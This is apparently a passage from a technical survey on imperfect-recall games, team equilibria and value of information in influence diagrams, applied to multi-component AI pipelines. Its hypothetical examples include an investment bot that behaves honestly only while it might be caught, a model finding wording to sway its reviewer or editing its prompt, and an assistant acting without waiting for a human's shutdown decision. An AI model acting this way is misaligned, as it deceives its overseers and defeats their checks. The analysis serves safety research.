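A modeller can also restore the existence of an equilibrium without adding agents, by testing changes to only one decision at a time. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) proves that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind, even with absent-minded players.

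Such an equilibrium can be a poor guide to what an agent should do. Suppose the shooter uses one rule for both picks. Against a coin-tossing goalkeeper, her average payoff is −1 + 2[p² + (1 − p)²], which is lowest at p = ½. Tossing a coin is then her worst rule, but it is still a causal equilibrium because changing one pick leaves her average payoff at 0. There is no evidential equilibrium, because the evidential test changes both picks together. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, one appears only if the payoff for shooting left when the goalkeeper also dives left rises from −1 to at least 3.

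### One secret coin

The shooter can do better by tossing a single coin before the game, going left twice on heads and right twice on tails. Her picks always agree, so she scores half the time and averages 1 whatever the goalkeeper does. If he dives each way half the time, no plan earns her more than 1. Together, these strategies form an equilibrium in mixed policies. Two teammates can do the same if they toss the coin together beforehand, but the equilibria worth −1 remain because the teammates can still ignore the coin.

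Researchers disagree about whether a forgetful agent should have this option. In *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) object that coordinating actions across decisions implicitly assumes memory. *Imperfect-Recall Games* sets mixed policies aside for the same reason. A shooter who remembers how the coin fell can work out her first pick, so she has not really forgotten it. Carminati and colleagues consider teams that can talk before the game but not during it. Such a team can pick a plan at random together beforehand and follow it without further communication.

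For a pipeline, the choice depends on how the system is built. Fox and colleagues represent a mixed policy by adding a node for the initial random draw, with an information edge to each of the agent's decisions. A mixed policy therefore changes the diagram, so it is unfair to compare one agent using a mixed policy with a team whose members sample separately. The agent's higher payoff comes from the extra edges, and a team with the same edges could get it too.

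With separate sampling, each call makes an independent random draw. A common seed is a new random number that the script draws for each run, puts in both prompts and hides from the opponent. Here it raises the best guaranteed payoff from 0 to 1, although it never raised the best score when there was no opponent.

The seed has to stay secret, because an intruder who always sees it can always hide on the other server, which leaves the pipeline with −1. If the intruder sees the seed with probability r, the pipeline averages 1 − 2r, so the seed is better than separate sampling only if r is below ½. Reusing a seed is also risky, because an intruder who watches a few runs can learn it.

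Longer pipelines gain more from a common seed. If ten calls have to pick the same side, they can guarantee success in at most about one run in 1,000 when they sample separately, compared with half of all runs when they share a seed.

The two-call pipeline would work just as well if the first call tossed its own coin and passed its choice to the second, which copied it. Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem generalises this by showing that, under perfect recall, any mixed policy has a behavioural policy that produces the same outcomes. For a forgetful agent, only the reverse holds. Every behavioural policy has a mixed equivalent, though the mixed policy can take exponentially more numbers to write down. For an absent-minded agent, neither direction holds, because independent draws from one rule can be useful. Fox and colleagues therefore also allow behavioural mixtures, which randomise both at the start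 and at each decision.

### Team-maxmin equilibria

If an opponent can study a team's rules, the team may care most about what it can guarantee. von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced a solution concept for this. The members choose separate policies x₁, …, xₙ to achieve

max over x₁, …, xₙ of [min over y of u(x₁, …, xₙ, y)],

where y is the opponent's policy and u is the team's expected payoff. The opponent may know the members' probabilities but not the results of their random draws. In the shoot-out, the solution is for both teammates to toss coins, which guarantees 0. In the correlated version, the team chooses a probability distribution over joint plans, and the value is 1.

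Carminati and colleagues explain that the separate policies need not be an equilibrium if one player controls the whole team. But von Stengel and Koller showed that, against a single opponent, these policies are the team's best Nash equilibria when each member is its own player. This matches the shoot-out, where the team's three equilibria are worth 0, −1 and −1.

The shoot-out also shows why this works. If one teammate goes left with probability ½ + ε, the team's average rises by 2ε when the goalkeeper dives right and falls by 2ε when he dives left. A goalkeeper who dives each way half the time cancels the two effects, so neither teammate can gain by changing alone. He can't also cancel the gain from both changing together.

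Suppose the game is zero-sum, the opponent has perfect recall and the agent is forgetful but not absent-minded. Together, these results imply that the one-agent model then has an equilibrium in behavioural policies only if a common seed would not increase the payoff the agent can guarantee. Once the opponent's policy is fixed, some deterministic plan is a best reply, so the lowest payoff to which the opponent can limit the agent is the same with or without a seed. This payoff is therefore the value of the game with a seed. The most the agent can guarantee by sampling separately is the team-maxmin value, and an equilibrium requires the two values to be equal.

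Researchers also apply the team concept to systems with one owner. *Team-Maxmin Equilibrium*, a later study of how much teams lose by not correlating, describes an agent that controls several resources that can't communicate, as is common in security. It notes that a team-maxmin equilibrium always exists and is unique except in degenerate cases. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the existence result to some games with infinitely many possible policies. For the correlated version, *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) treats the team as a single player because its members have identical payoffs.

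So the owner of the inspection pipeline can still get advice from the one-agent model. If the intruder can study the pipeline and there is no common seed, the owner should have both calls toss coins, even though this is not an equilibrium. The owner should then treat 0 as a guarantee, not as a prediction of how a jointly trained pipeline will behave.

### An eavesdropper on the message pipeline

An example by Carminati and colleagues adds an opponent to what is essentially the message pipeline. The first player sees a random bit and sends a one-bit message. A teammate and an opponent both read the message and guess the bit. The team gets 1 if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong, and −1 otherwise.

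With separate sampling, the team can't tell the teammate anything without also telling the opponent. Suppose that after some message the bit is 1 with probability m, and the teammate guesses 1 with probability q. The opponent can limit the team's chance of winning to the smaller of mq and (1 − m)(1 − q), which is at most ¼, just as in the shoot-out. The team-maxmin value is therefore −½.

A shared coin, used as a one-bit encryption key, raises this to 0. On heads, the first player sends the true bit and the teammate repeats it. On tails, the first player sends the opposite bit and the teammate inverts it. The teammate is always right, while the opponent, who doesn't know how the coin fell, is right only half the time.

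Without an opponent, having two equally good codes was a problem for the team because the members might choose different ones. Against an eavesdropper, the team can use the second code to hide the message, provided that both teammates know which code is in use. The two values differ by ½, so the pipeline with an eavesdropper has no equilibrium if one agent owns both calls and samples separately for each, but it still has one if the calls have separate owners.

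The point at which an agent sees the random number can also matter. Fox and colleagues show this with their job-market example, in which the applicant is equally likely to be hardworking or lazy and chooses between two signals. In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, where a mediator gives each side its full plan at the start, the employer never hires, so the applicant gets 0 and the employer gets 6.

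Now suppose the mediator waits until the applicant's type is settled, and then tells only a hardworking applicant which of the two signals it has drawn at random. The employer learns whether the applicant sent that signal, and hires her if she did. A lazy applicant has to guess and is right half the time. The average payoffs rise to 3.5 and 6.5. If the mediator gave the applicant her full plan at the start, she would know the right signal even when lazy, and sending it would no longer distinguish hardworking applicants from lazy ones.

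### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

In the one-agent model, even finding out whether an equilibrium exists is hard. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that distinguishing games with an exact equilibrium from games without even an approximate one is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Problems in Σ₂ᴾ involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply, and researchers believe this class is larger than NP. The result holds even for zero-sum games without absent-mindedness.

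The proof places the shoot-out inside a larger game. Any equilibrium has to avoid the shoot-out, and the opponent will avoid it only if the first player can secure a high enough payoff elsewhere. Determining whether the first player can do so is itself hard. These results concern difficulty relative to the size of the full game tree. For influence diagrams, which are more compact, Fox and colleagues prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so no fast method can solve every case.

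If each decision has its own owner, an equilibrium always exists, but it still has to be computed. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) settles the remaining cases for teams whose members each choose one action. The first row of the table gives its results and earlier ones for a single opponent. The other rows come from Carminati and colleagues and apply to game trees without absent-mindedness. PPAD is the complexity class whose hardest problems include finding a Nash equilibrium in general two-player games. Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time with an instant solver for NP problems, and it is contained in Σ₂ᴾ.

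| Task | Against one opponent | Against another team |
|---|---|---|
| Find any equilibrium between separate players | CLS-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Decide whether separate sampling can guarantee a target payoff | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Decide whether a common seed can guarantee a target payoff | NP-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |

The PPAD result holds even when each side has only two players, and at moderate precision. Anagnostides and colleagues say it helps explain why some natural learning methods fail to converge in such games. A developer who trains several components against several adversarial ones therefore can't count on the training converging, even though an equilibrium exists.

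For a forgetful agent that samples separately, Zheng and colleagues offer a method that either approaches an equilibrium or certifies that none exists. Every expected payoff is a polynomial in the rules' probabilities, so the method looks for proofs in the form of sums of squares, which can't be negative. The shoot-out gives a small example of such a proof. When p + q = 1, an equilibrium would need −(2p − 1)² to be at least 1, which is impossible. For almost all games the method finishes after finitely many steps, though each step requires solving a larger problem than the last.

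Carminati and colleagues assume a common seed and replace the forgetful player with a coordinator who has perfect recall. In a poker game with two colluding players, the coordinator sees the bets but not the private cards, so it gives the next player an instruction for each card they might hold. The player follows the instruction for the card they do hold, and the coordinator can then use the resulting bet to rule out some of the cards. A real game doesn't need a coordinator, because teammates who randomly choose a plan together beforehand can each simulate one.

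The time and memory this method needs depend heavily on how much each teammate knows that the other doesn't. In a simplified poker game with about 1.3 million positions but only two card ranks, it took 18 seconds to set up and another 25 to reach high precision, whereas the best earlier method had not reached a tenth of that precision after six hours. In a game with about 33,000 positions but twelve ranks, this method ran out of memory, while the earlier one finished in under two seconds.

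## Incentives: what each model says a component has reason to observe or influence

Before stopping one component from seeing an input, perhaps because the input contains personal data, a developer would like to know how much the pipeline depends on that component having it. The usual measure is the value of information, which Howard introduced in 1966. When there are several decisions, this value depends on whether the other components can change their rules once the input is gone, and the one-agent and team models differ on whether they can.

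### Two values for the same observation

Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, define the value of information for diagrams with any number of decisions. The value of an observation to a decision is how much removing the arrow between them lowers the best expected payoff that any plan can reach. The observation is material if this value is positive.

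Every rule may change once the arrow has gone, so this definition fits the one-agent model. Let Rᵢ be the set of rules for decision i, let Rᵢ⁻ be the rules in Rᵢ that ignore the observation, and let d₋ᵢ stand for the rules at all the other decisions. The one-agent value is

[max of J(dᵢ, d₋ᵢ) over dᵢ in Rᵢ and every d₋ᵢ] − [max of J(dᵢ, d₋ᵢ) over dᵢ in Rᵢ⁻ and every d₋ᵢ].

A team member controls only its own rule. If its teammates carry on with the rules d₋ᵢ, losing the observation costs

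[max of J(dᵢ, d₋ᵢ) over dᵢ in Rᵢ] − [max of J(dᵢ, d₋ᵢ) over dᵢ in Rᵢ⁻].

This is the fixed-teammate value. It can vary with the rules the teammates follow, whereas each observation has a single one-agent value once the diagram's probabilities and payoffs are given.

In the message pipeline, a first call that can't observe the bit Z has to use p₀ = p₁. The message then doesn't depend on the bit, so the score is ½ whatever the second call does. The best score when the first call observes Z is 1, so the one-agent value of Z at the first call is 1 − ½ = ½.

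For the team, let b = q₁ − q₀ again measure how strongly the output depends on the message. The first call's best score is ½(1 + |b|) with the bit and ½ without it, so the fixed-teammate value is |b|/2. This is ½ when the second call copies or inverts the message, 0.3 when it copies noisily with b = 0.6, and 0 at the babbling equilibrium. So if a developer blocks the first call's input and the score doesn't change, the task could still need that input, because the second call's output may not depend on the message.

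### A stop instruction that two stages can see

In the message pipeline, the one-agent value was at least as high as the fixed-teammate value. The reverse holds when two components can do the same job.

Suppose a pipeline has two stages, A and B. Both see an instruction Z, which is equally likely to be "stop" or "continue". Each stage either halts or doesn't, without seeing what the other does, and the run stops if at least one of them halts. The score is 1 if the outcome matches the instruction and 0 otherwise.

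Suppose that A halts exactly when the instruction is to stop and B never halts, which scores 1. In the team model, B's rule stays fixed, so if A cannot observe Z, it can only guess, and the score falls to ½. In the one-agent model, both rules can change, so B can obey the instruction while A never halts, and the score stays at 1. Observing Z is therefore worth ½ to A in the team model and nothing in the one-agent model.

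There are two other deterministic plans that score 1. The table shows the loss from removing Z under each of the three.

| Plan | Loss from removing Z at A, with B fixed | Loss from removing Z at B, with A fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Only A obeys | ½ | 0 |
| Only B obeys | 0 | ½ |
| Both obey | 0 | 0 |

The one-agent value is 0 at each stage. But removing Z from both stages at once lowers the payoff by ½ in either model, so it would be wrong to add up the separate values and conclude that the pipeline doesn't need the instruction.

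In an intermediate case, A always obeys, while B halts with probability s on a "stop" and never halts on a "continue". If A loses Z, its best fixed action is not to halt, which scores ½(1 + s), so the loss is (1 − s)/2. The more reliable B is as a backup, the less the pipeline depends on A.

Whether the decisions belong to one agent or a team affects what an analyst can infer about corrigible behaviour. For problems with one decision, Everitt and colleagues say that the decision has a response incentive for a variable if, under every optimal policy, some change to the variable would change the decision. They note that a designer may want an AI system to have this incentive for its shutdown button. Here, A has a response incentive for Z if B never halts, because obeying is then A's only optimal rule, but not if B obeys. If a single owner chooses both rules, neither stage has a response incentive,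 because only one of them needs to obey.

Carey and colleagues similarly explain that materiality matters for safety because, if a corrective instruction reaches a decision only through immaterial observations, some optimal policies ignore it. This inference holds for a single decision but can fail when there are two. In the pipeline here, Z is immaterial at both stages, and each stage taken separately can ignore it under some optimal plan, but no optimal plan has both stages ignoring it.

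*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies shutdown in a team of a human and an assistant, who share a payoff but can have different information. The assistant can either act or wait for the human's decision. If the assistant's observations are only a garbled version of the human's, and therefore redundant, at least one optimal pair of policies has the assistant always wait.

The proof starts with the case where the assistant observes exactly what the human observes. The assistant then knows nothing that the human doesn't, so some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always wait. Garbling the assistant's observations doesn't change this pair's payoff, because the assistant waits whatever it observes. Garbling also can't let any other pair achieve more than the previous best payoff, so this pair is still optimal.

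As with stage A, this shows only that a suitable optimum exists. If there are other optimal pairs, training may produce one in which the assistant acts on its own observations and the human has little influence.

### Why the fixed-teammate value is never lower at an optimum

At any team optimum, the fixed-teammate value of an observation is at least its one-agent value, as in the stop example.

Let d* be a team optimum and J* its expected payoff. With the observation available, no plan does better than J*, and member i reaches J* by following its part of d*. Both values therefore start from J*. They differ only in what they subtract:

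- The fixed-teammate value subtracts the best payoff from rules in Rᵢ⁻ combined with the teammates' current rules, d*₋ᵢ.
- The one-agent value subtracts the best payoff from rules in Rᵢ⁻ combined with any rules for the teammates.

The second maximum covers every plan in the first, and usually more, so it is at least as large. Subtracting it from J* therefore gives a value that is no larger. The two values are equal exactly when some best plan without the observation keeps the teammates' current rules.

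If the one-agent value is positive, the member needs the observation at every team optimum. If it is 0, the member ignores the observation in at least one best plan, and the fixed-teammate value at that optimum is also 0. But the team may be at a different optimum where the fixed-teammate value is positive, as it is when only A obeys the stop instruction.

The proof requires d* to be optimal, not just an equilibrium. At the babbling equilibrium of the message pipeline, the first call's best payoff with the bit is ½ instead of 1, which lowers the fixed-teammate value to 0, below the one-agent value of ½.

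This suggests using the two values for different purposes. Someone about to block an input in a running system without retraining it needs the fixed-teammate value for the current rules. Deciding whether to retrain the entire system without the input requires the one-agent value, though only if training is likely to find a best plan.

### What the arrows alone can show

So far the probabilities and payoffs have been known. Safety analysts often have only the diagram, and want to know whether an observation could be valuable under some probabilities and payoffs that fit it. A graphical criterion is sound if every observation it rules out is worthless under all probabilities and payoffs that fit the diagram. It is complete if it also rules out every observation that is worthless under all of them.

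For diagrams with one decision, there is a complete criterion for which observations can be valuable. An observation O available at decision D is worthless if D and its other observations d-separate O from every payoff that D can affect. Everitt and colleagues prove that in every other case, some probabilities and payoffs make O valuable.

The proof constructs models in which observing O raises the best expected score. If the open path from O to the payoff has no colliders, the result of a fair coin flip is sent to both ends of the path, and the decision has to match it. Seeing O then raises the best expected score from ½ to 1. If the path has colliders, the proof uses a simple code. For example, suppose O and a hidden bit Q are independent fair coin flips, the agent also sees whether they differ, and the decision has to match Q. Neither O nor the comparison alone gives any information about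 Q, but together they reveal it, so removing O lowers the best expected score from 1 to ½.

This criterion also covers the fixed-teammate value, because fixing the teammates' rules makes their decisions behave like chance nodes and leaves only one decision. In the message pipeline, for example, the criterion correctly allows Z to be valuable to the first call, because Z has a direct arrow to the score. The criterion doesn't distinguish the copying equilibrium from babbling, because both have the same arrows.

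The one-agent value is harder to handle because the other decision rules can adapt. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) solves the problem for soluble diagrams. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered D₁, …, Dₙ so that the best rule for each decision doesn't depend on the rules used at earlier ones. Formally, each Dᵢ and its observations must d-separate the rules of all earlier decisions from the payoffs downstream of Dᵢ.

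Solubility doesn't depend on which agent owns which decision, so it matches sufficient recall when one agent owns them all and the stricter condition of sufficient information when a team does. The message pipeline and the stop example are both insoluble, since in each the best rule at one decision depends on the rule at the other.

The criterion for soluble diagrams applies to each arrow from an observation O to a decision. If the decision and its other observations d-separate O from the payoffs downstream of the decision, the analyst deletes the arrow. Deleting one arrow may make others deletable, but the order of deletion doesn't affect the final diagram. van Merwijk and colleagues prove that an observation of a chance node can be valuable exactly when its arrow remains in the final diagram.

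The difficult part of the proof is stopping a later decision from making an earlier one's observation unnecessary, as B could do for A. The proof does this by giving the later decision a task that it can complete only with the earlier one's help. In the simplest case, both decisions observe a random bit Z, and there are two other random bits, in positions 0 and 1. The first decision chooses a position, and the second observes that position and the bit in it. The second then names a position and a bit. The pair earns 1 if the named position contains the named bit, and another 1 if the named position equals Z.

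The best plan is to choose position Z at the first decision and repeat the observation at the second, which earns 2. Without Z, the first choice is blind and wrong half the time. When it is wrong, the best second decision is to name the right position and guess the bit, which earns 1.5 on average. The overall average is 1.75, so the one-agent value of Z at the first decision is ¼. If a teammate makes the second decision and always repeats the observation, the average without Z falls to 1.5 and the fixed-teammate value is ½. If the teammate were prepared for wrong first choices, the value would be ¼ again.

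The theorem doesn't cover observations of earlier decisions. Suppose one decision picks 0 or 1, a second sees the choice, and the score is 1 if the two match. The arrow between them survives deletion but has no value to a single agent who makes both decisions, because that agent can plan to choose 0 both times. Two teammates could also score 1 if the first tosses a coin and the second copies the result. With the first teammate's rule fixed, the arrow is then worth ½ to the second, as the inequality allows.

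van Merwijk and colleagues apply their result to an AI system that acts repeatedly after receiving suggestions from a human. They fix the human's policy and let all of the system's rules change together, and they find that each suggestion can be valuable to the system. The analysis therefore treats the human as a fixed teammate and the system's decisions as those of one agent. They reach the same verdict for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot and a human share a payoff that only the human knows. If the human can adapt too, the verdict might change, and the paper leaves diagrams with several agents to future work.

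Insoluble diagrams are still only partly understood. One of Carey and colleagues' motivating examples has the same structure as the message pipeline, and they ask whether the second call can benefit from seeing the message. The criterion for soluble diagrams doesn't apply, both because the pipeline isn't soluble and because the message is itself a decision. Lee and Bareinboim's stronger 2020 criterion can't rule the message out, but unless that criterion is complete, this doesn't show that the message can be material. Carey and colleagues show it directly with the copying task, where the best score is 1 with the message and ½ without it.

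They then extend this construction to a wide class of insoluble diagrams, and prove that one of the conditions in Lee and Bareinboim's criterion is necessary. It is still unknown whether the whole criterion is complete, because other decisions can pass on the missing information in ways that are hard to block. In one example, the best payoff is 10.99 with an observation and 10.95 without it. If two further decisions are added, a plan can reach 11 with or without the observation. The outputs of the two new decisions differ exactly when the missing bit is 1, so observing both outputs at a decision is enough to work out the bit.

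This works only if several rules change together. A single owner can change them all at once, but a team member who loses an observation can't count on two colleagues to start sending a coded version of it. So the open problem concerns the one-agent value, and the older one-decision criterion is enough for a team whose rules are fixed. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for simplifying what an agent observes without lowering its best payoff. It can show that some observations are unnecessary, but it doesn't settle the cases where the condition fails.

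### Influencing a colleague, or leaving oneself a note

An analyst may also want to know what a component has reason to influence. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive for this purpose, again for diagrams with one decision. Let D be the decision, X some other variable and U the payoff. For an alternative action d, let X_d be the value that X would have taken under d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy and for some observations the agent might have,

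E[U with X replaced by X_d] ≠ E[U].

Everything else the decision affects stays as it was, so the comparison isolates the decision's influence through X. For a system that recommends posts, the comparison is between the clicks the chosen post gets and the clicks the same post would have got if a different post had shaped the user's opinions. If these differ, the system's influence on opinions is a means of getting clicks. Such an incentive is possible exactly when the diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to a payoff.

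The message pipeline has a path of this kind, from the first call's message through the second call's output to the score. Suppose the second call copies the message it receives. When the bit is 1, the first call writes 1 and the pipeline scores 1. If we replace the second call's output with what it would have output after a message of 0, the score falls to 0. The first call therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the second call's output. At the babbling equilibrium, the second call gives the same output whatever the message, so the incentive disappears.

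In the team model, this is an incentive to influence a colleague. In the one-agent model, the second output is the agent's own later action, and the message is like a note to itself. The definition covers only one decision, but the calculation is the same if we fix the agent's later rule. Both of the single agent's best plans, copying twice and inverting twice, rely on the message, so the agent always has a reason to make it informative.

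The difference in description matters when the second component is meant to check the first. A company would be happy for a model to leave itself useful notes, but much less happy for it to find the wording that gets a reviewer's approval. The two cases can have the same arrows and the same common score, and an analyst who assigns both decisions to one agent may never ask whether the reviewer is still independent.

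The two models can also differ on whether the incentive exists. Suppose two calls both read the bit, and each sends a one-bit message to a third call, which outputs its guess. In the current plan, the first reader copies the bit, the second always sends 0, and the third call repeats the first reader's message. With the other rules fixed, the first reader fully controls the output. But a single owner could do just as well by relying on the second reader instead. If we require the incentive to hold under every optimal plan, as Everitt and colleagues do for one decision, the first reader does not have it.

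Carey and colleagues describe a related test for intentional manipulation. An agent can intentionally influence a variable through a chain that includes other decisions only if the observation linking each of those decisions to the chain is material. The first reader's message is immaterial to the third call in the one-agent sense, because the second reader could supply the bit instead. The test would therefore find no manipulation by the first reader, even though the third call currently repeats whatever the first reader writes. The fixed-teammate value of the message is ½, which is a more useful warning about the current pipeline.

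Everitt and colleagues also discuss the value of control, which measures how much an agent would gain if it could choose how a variable responds to its inputs. For the first call in the message pipeline, choosing the second call's rule would raise the best score from ½(1 + |b|) to 1, a gain of (1 − |b|)/2. The value of seeing the bit was |b|/2, so in this pipeline the two values always add up to ½. As the second call becomes less responsive, the first call gains less from seeing the bit and more from choosing the second call's rule.

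That gain isn't an incentive if the first call can't change the second call's rule. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) makes this distinction because incentives are supposed to predict behaviour, and an agent can't act on a wish to control something it can't influence. But a small change to the system, such as letting the first call edit the second call's prompt, can give the first call that influence. The diagram then needs a new arrow, and the first call may have a reason to edit the prompt. In the one-agent model the owner already chooses both rules, so at a best plan it has nothing to gain from such an arrow.

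Changing the score can remove an unwanted incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. This removes the path to the payoff through the user's real opinions, though the system still has a reason to raise the predicted clicks. A developer could similarly score a writing model on the verdict of a frozen copy of its reviewer, so that swaying the live reviewer doesn't raise the score. This works only if changes in the live reviewer cannot affect the frozen copy, and the writing model may still learn to exploit the copy's mistakes.

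These conclusions about incentives depend on using the right diagram and assigning each decision to the right agent. Kenton and colleagues identify an error of this kind in how actor–critic systems have been modelled. In these systems, one part of a learner acts and another evaluates it.

### What remembering is worth

The value of information concerns one arrow at a time. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure what an agent gains from getting back everything it has forgotten. They compare the original game with a version in which the agent remembers all its earlier observations and actions but learns nothing else. The value of recall is a ratio:

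value of recall = (agent's expected payoff with perfect recall) / (agent's expected payoff in the original game).

The analyst also has to choose what counts as a solution, such as the best plan or the worst stage-by-stage equilibrium, and apply that choice to both games.

If the solution is the best plan, the screeners from the earlier section have a value of recall of 4/3, because remembering the first bit and flag raises the score from ¾ to 1. The absent-minded driver's value is 3, since she earns 4 with perfect recall and 4/3 without it. Berker and colleagues prove upper bounds that depend on how often the agent has to act absent-mindedly and how many outcomes chance can produce. Their bound for the driver is 4, close to the actual value of 3. With neither chance nor absent-mindedness, the value of recall at the best plan is exactly 1.

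In the message pipeline, perfect recall adds an arrow from the bit to the second call, which can then output the bit directly, so every stage-by-stage equilibrium scores 1. In the original pipeline, these equilibria score 1 if the calls copy or invert, and ½ if they babble. The value of recall is therefore 1/1 = 1 for the best equilibrium and 1/½ = 2 for the worst.

Both figures also apply when the first member of a team starts to share everything with the second, because the team's Nash equilibria are the same. Sharing everything adds nothing to the score if the members already use the message well, and doubles it if they were ignoring the message. A developer who measures a large gain from a shared memory can't tell from the gain whether the old message was too short or the components had never learned to use it.

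Extra memory never lowers the value of the best plan for an agent with no opponents, since the agent can ignore the memory. But it can add a worse equilibrium, as in a one-player game from Berker and colleagues. The game's only equilibrium is worth 1 until perfect recall adds a second, which can be worth almost nothing. In the second equilibrium, the player avoids a branch because she would act badly there, and she never corrects the bad action because she never reaches the branch. The shipyard managers had the same problem, and ruling out plans with careless responses to unreached situations removes it.

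With other players involved, recall can hurt even at sensible equilibria. In another of their examples, Alice considers using an investment bot, first in a free trial and then with real money. A bot that can't tell whether the trial is over behaves honestly both times, because cheating would probably get it caught in the trial. Alice therefore trusts it, and both profit. If the bot could remember the trial, it would behave honestly during it and steal the money afterwards. Alice would foresee this and walk away, leaving both worse off.

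### The largest possible gain from information

These figures all assume that the payoffs are known. In October 2026, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, removed that assumption. They ask how much a given improvement in information could ever be worth, if one may choose any payoffs that aren't negative. The result is again a ratio:

largest gain = max over payoffs of (best expected payoff with the extra information / best expected payoff without it).

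A developer can use this number before settling on a score. If it is small, the extra information can't help much, whatever the system's task is. The paper assumes no absent-mindedness, so the number is the same for a forgetful agent and for a team that follows its best plan.

The largest possible gain from the extra information can be calculated by drawing a conflict graph for each deterministic plan that uses it. The graph's points are the outcomes the plan can lead to. A line connects two outcomes if no plan without the extra information could lead to both, because they need different actions in situations that look the same. Each outcome gets a weight, such that any group of outcomes with no lines between them weighs at most 1 in total. The largest total weight that all the outcomes can have is the graph's fractional chromatic number. Berker and colleagues prove that the largest possible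 gain equals the highest fractional chromatic number among these graphs.

The weights correspond to payoffs, adjusted for the probabilities of the chance events. The total weight from an informed plan can include every outcome on its list, but the total from an uninformed plan is at most 1 because it can include only outcomes that don't conflict with each other.

This applies to the message pipeline, with perfect recall as the extra information. An informed plan leads to two outcomes, one for each value of the bit. Suppose the first call always writes 0 and the second outputs the bit. Without recall, the second call must give the same output after the same message, so the two outcomes conflict. Each can have a weight of 1, and the largest gain is 2.

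Under the pipeline's ordinary score, recall doesn't improve on the best plan, because the message can carry the bit. If the pipeline instead scores only when the message is 0 and the output matches the bit, the message is useless as a signal, and the best score is ½ without recall and 1 with it. A developer who later penalises one of the two messages, perhaps because a filter flags it, could therefore make memory useful where it previously made no difference.

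The answer for the screeners is also 2, although recall raised the best score by a factor of only 4/3 under their original scoring rule. Recall doubles the best score if the second screener has to flag exactly when the first screener's bit is 1, because that screener gets this right half the time without recall and always with it.

The largest gain from recall is not always a whole number. Berker and colleagues construct a problem in which chance leads to one of five equally valuable outcomes, arranged in a ring so that each conflicts with its two neighbours. An informed plan can secure all five, but an uninformed one can secure at most two, because any three would include a pair of neighbours, so the gain, measured as a ratio, is 5/2. By contrast, when an agent already has perfect recall and then learns everything else about its situation, the largest gain is always a whole number.

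The number is hard to compute in general. Deciding whether it reaches a given threshold is NP-complete for an agent with perfect recall that gains full information, and Σ₂ᴾ-complete for a forgetful agent that gains perfect recall. The second problem is harder because, even given an informed plan, it may be hard to check how much the uninformed plans can achieve.

The number limits the gain only if the team uses its best plan both before and after the change. In the earlier matching example, where two decisions have to agree, there are no chance events and the largest gain from recall is a factor of 1, so a best plan gains nothing from memory. But if both members toss coins, they match half the time and neither can improve the score alone. Letting the second member see the first one's choice then doubles the score.

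## Can experiments tell one agent from a team?

So far the modeller has stated who owns each decision. Kenton and colleagues propose finding this out by experiment. They prove that their method works under certain assumptions, but those assumptions exclude teams with a common payoff, where experiments would be most useful.

### Changing the rules and watching what adapts

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge different prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

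Their main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses right reaches it 70 per cent of the time. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left instead.

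The mouse has to be able to learn about the change. An experimenter who moves the cheese in a single trial, after the mouse has settled on a rule, learns nothing about how the mouse chooses rules. The experimenter has to make the change across many trials and wait for the mouse to adapt. For a machine-learning system this usually means retraining, so each comparison can require a training run.

The experiments build up a mechanised graph, in which every variable has a node for its governing rule. The procedure has three steps:

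1. **Find the arrows between rules.** Hold everything else fixed, vary one rule and watch another. If the second rule changes in any such test, draw an arrow to it from the first.
2. **Mark the terminal arrows.** An arrow from W's rule to V's rule is terminal if it passes two checks. V's rule must still respond when W can no longer affect anything else, and it must stop responding when V can no longer affect anything.
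3. **Label and group the variables.** A terminal arrow runs from a utility's rule to a decision's rule. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows, directly or through others, belong to the same agent.

Terminal arrows distinguish what an agent values in itself from what it values as a means. The mouse responds to changes in where the cheese is, and the arrow representing this response is terminal. It also responds to changes in how slippery the ice is, but only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If its position no longer affected that, the mouse would ignore the ice, so the arrow representing its response to the ice is not terminal.

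The results also depend on whether the modeller includes the process that created a system. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Similarly, a trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent by this definition, while the policy together with its training process is. Someone who tests a pipeline of frozen models without retraining them may therefore find no agents.

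These experiments can reveal dependencies that an ordinary influence diagram leaves out. The previous section described a proposal to reward a recommender system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, to remove its incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the prediction model learns from past users, a change in how people react to recommendations also changes the predicted clicks. The recommender's policy then adapts to how its posts influence people, even though the diagram has no path from their opinions to its payoff.

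### The procedure on the message pipeline

Suppose the experimenter reverses the scoring of the message pipeline, so that it earns 1 when the output differs from the bit. If either call always copies, the other switches from copying to inverting. Both calls' rules therefore have a terminal arrow from the score, and the procedure assigns both calls to one agent. The procedure would give the same result if two companies had built and trained the calls separately, because each call would respond in the same way.

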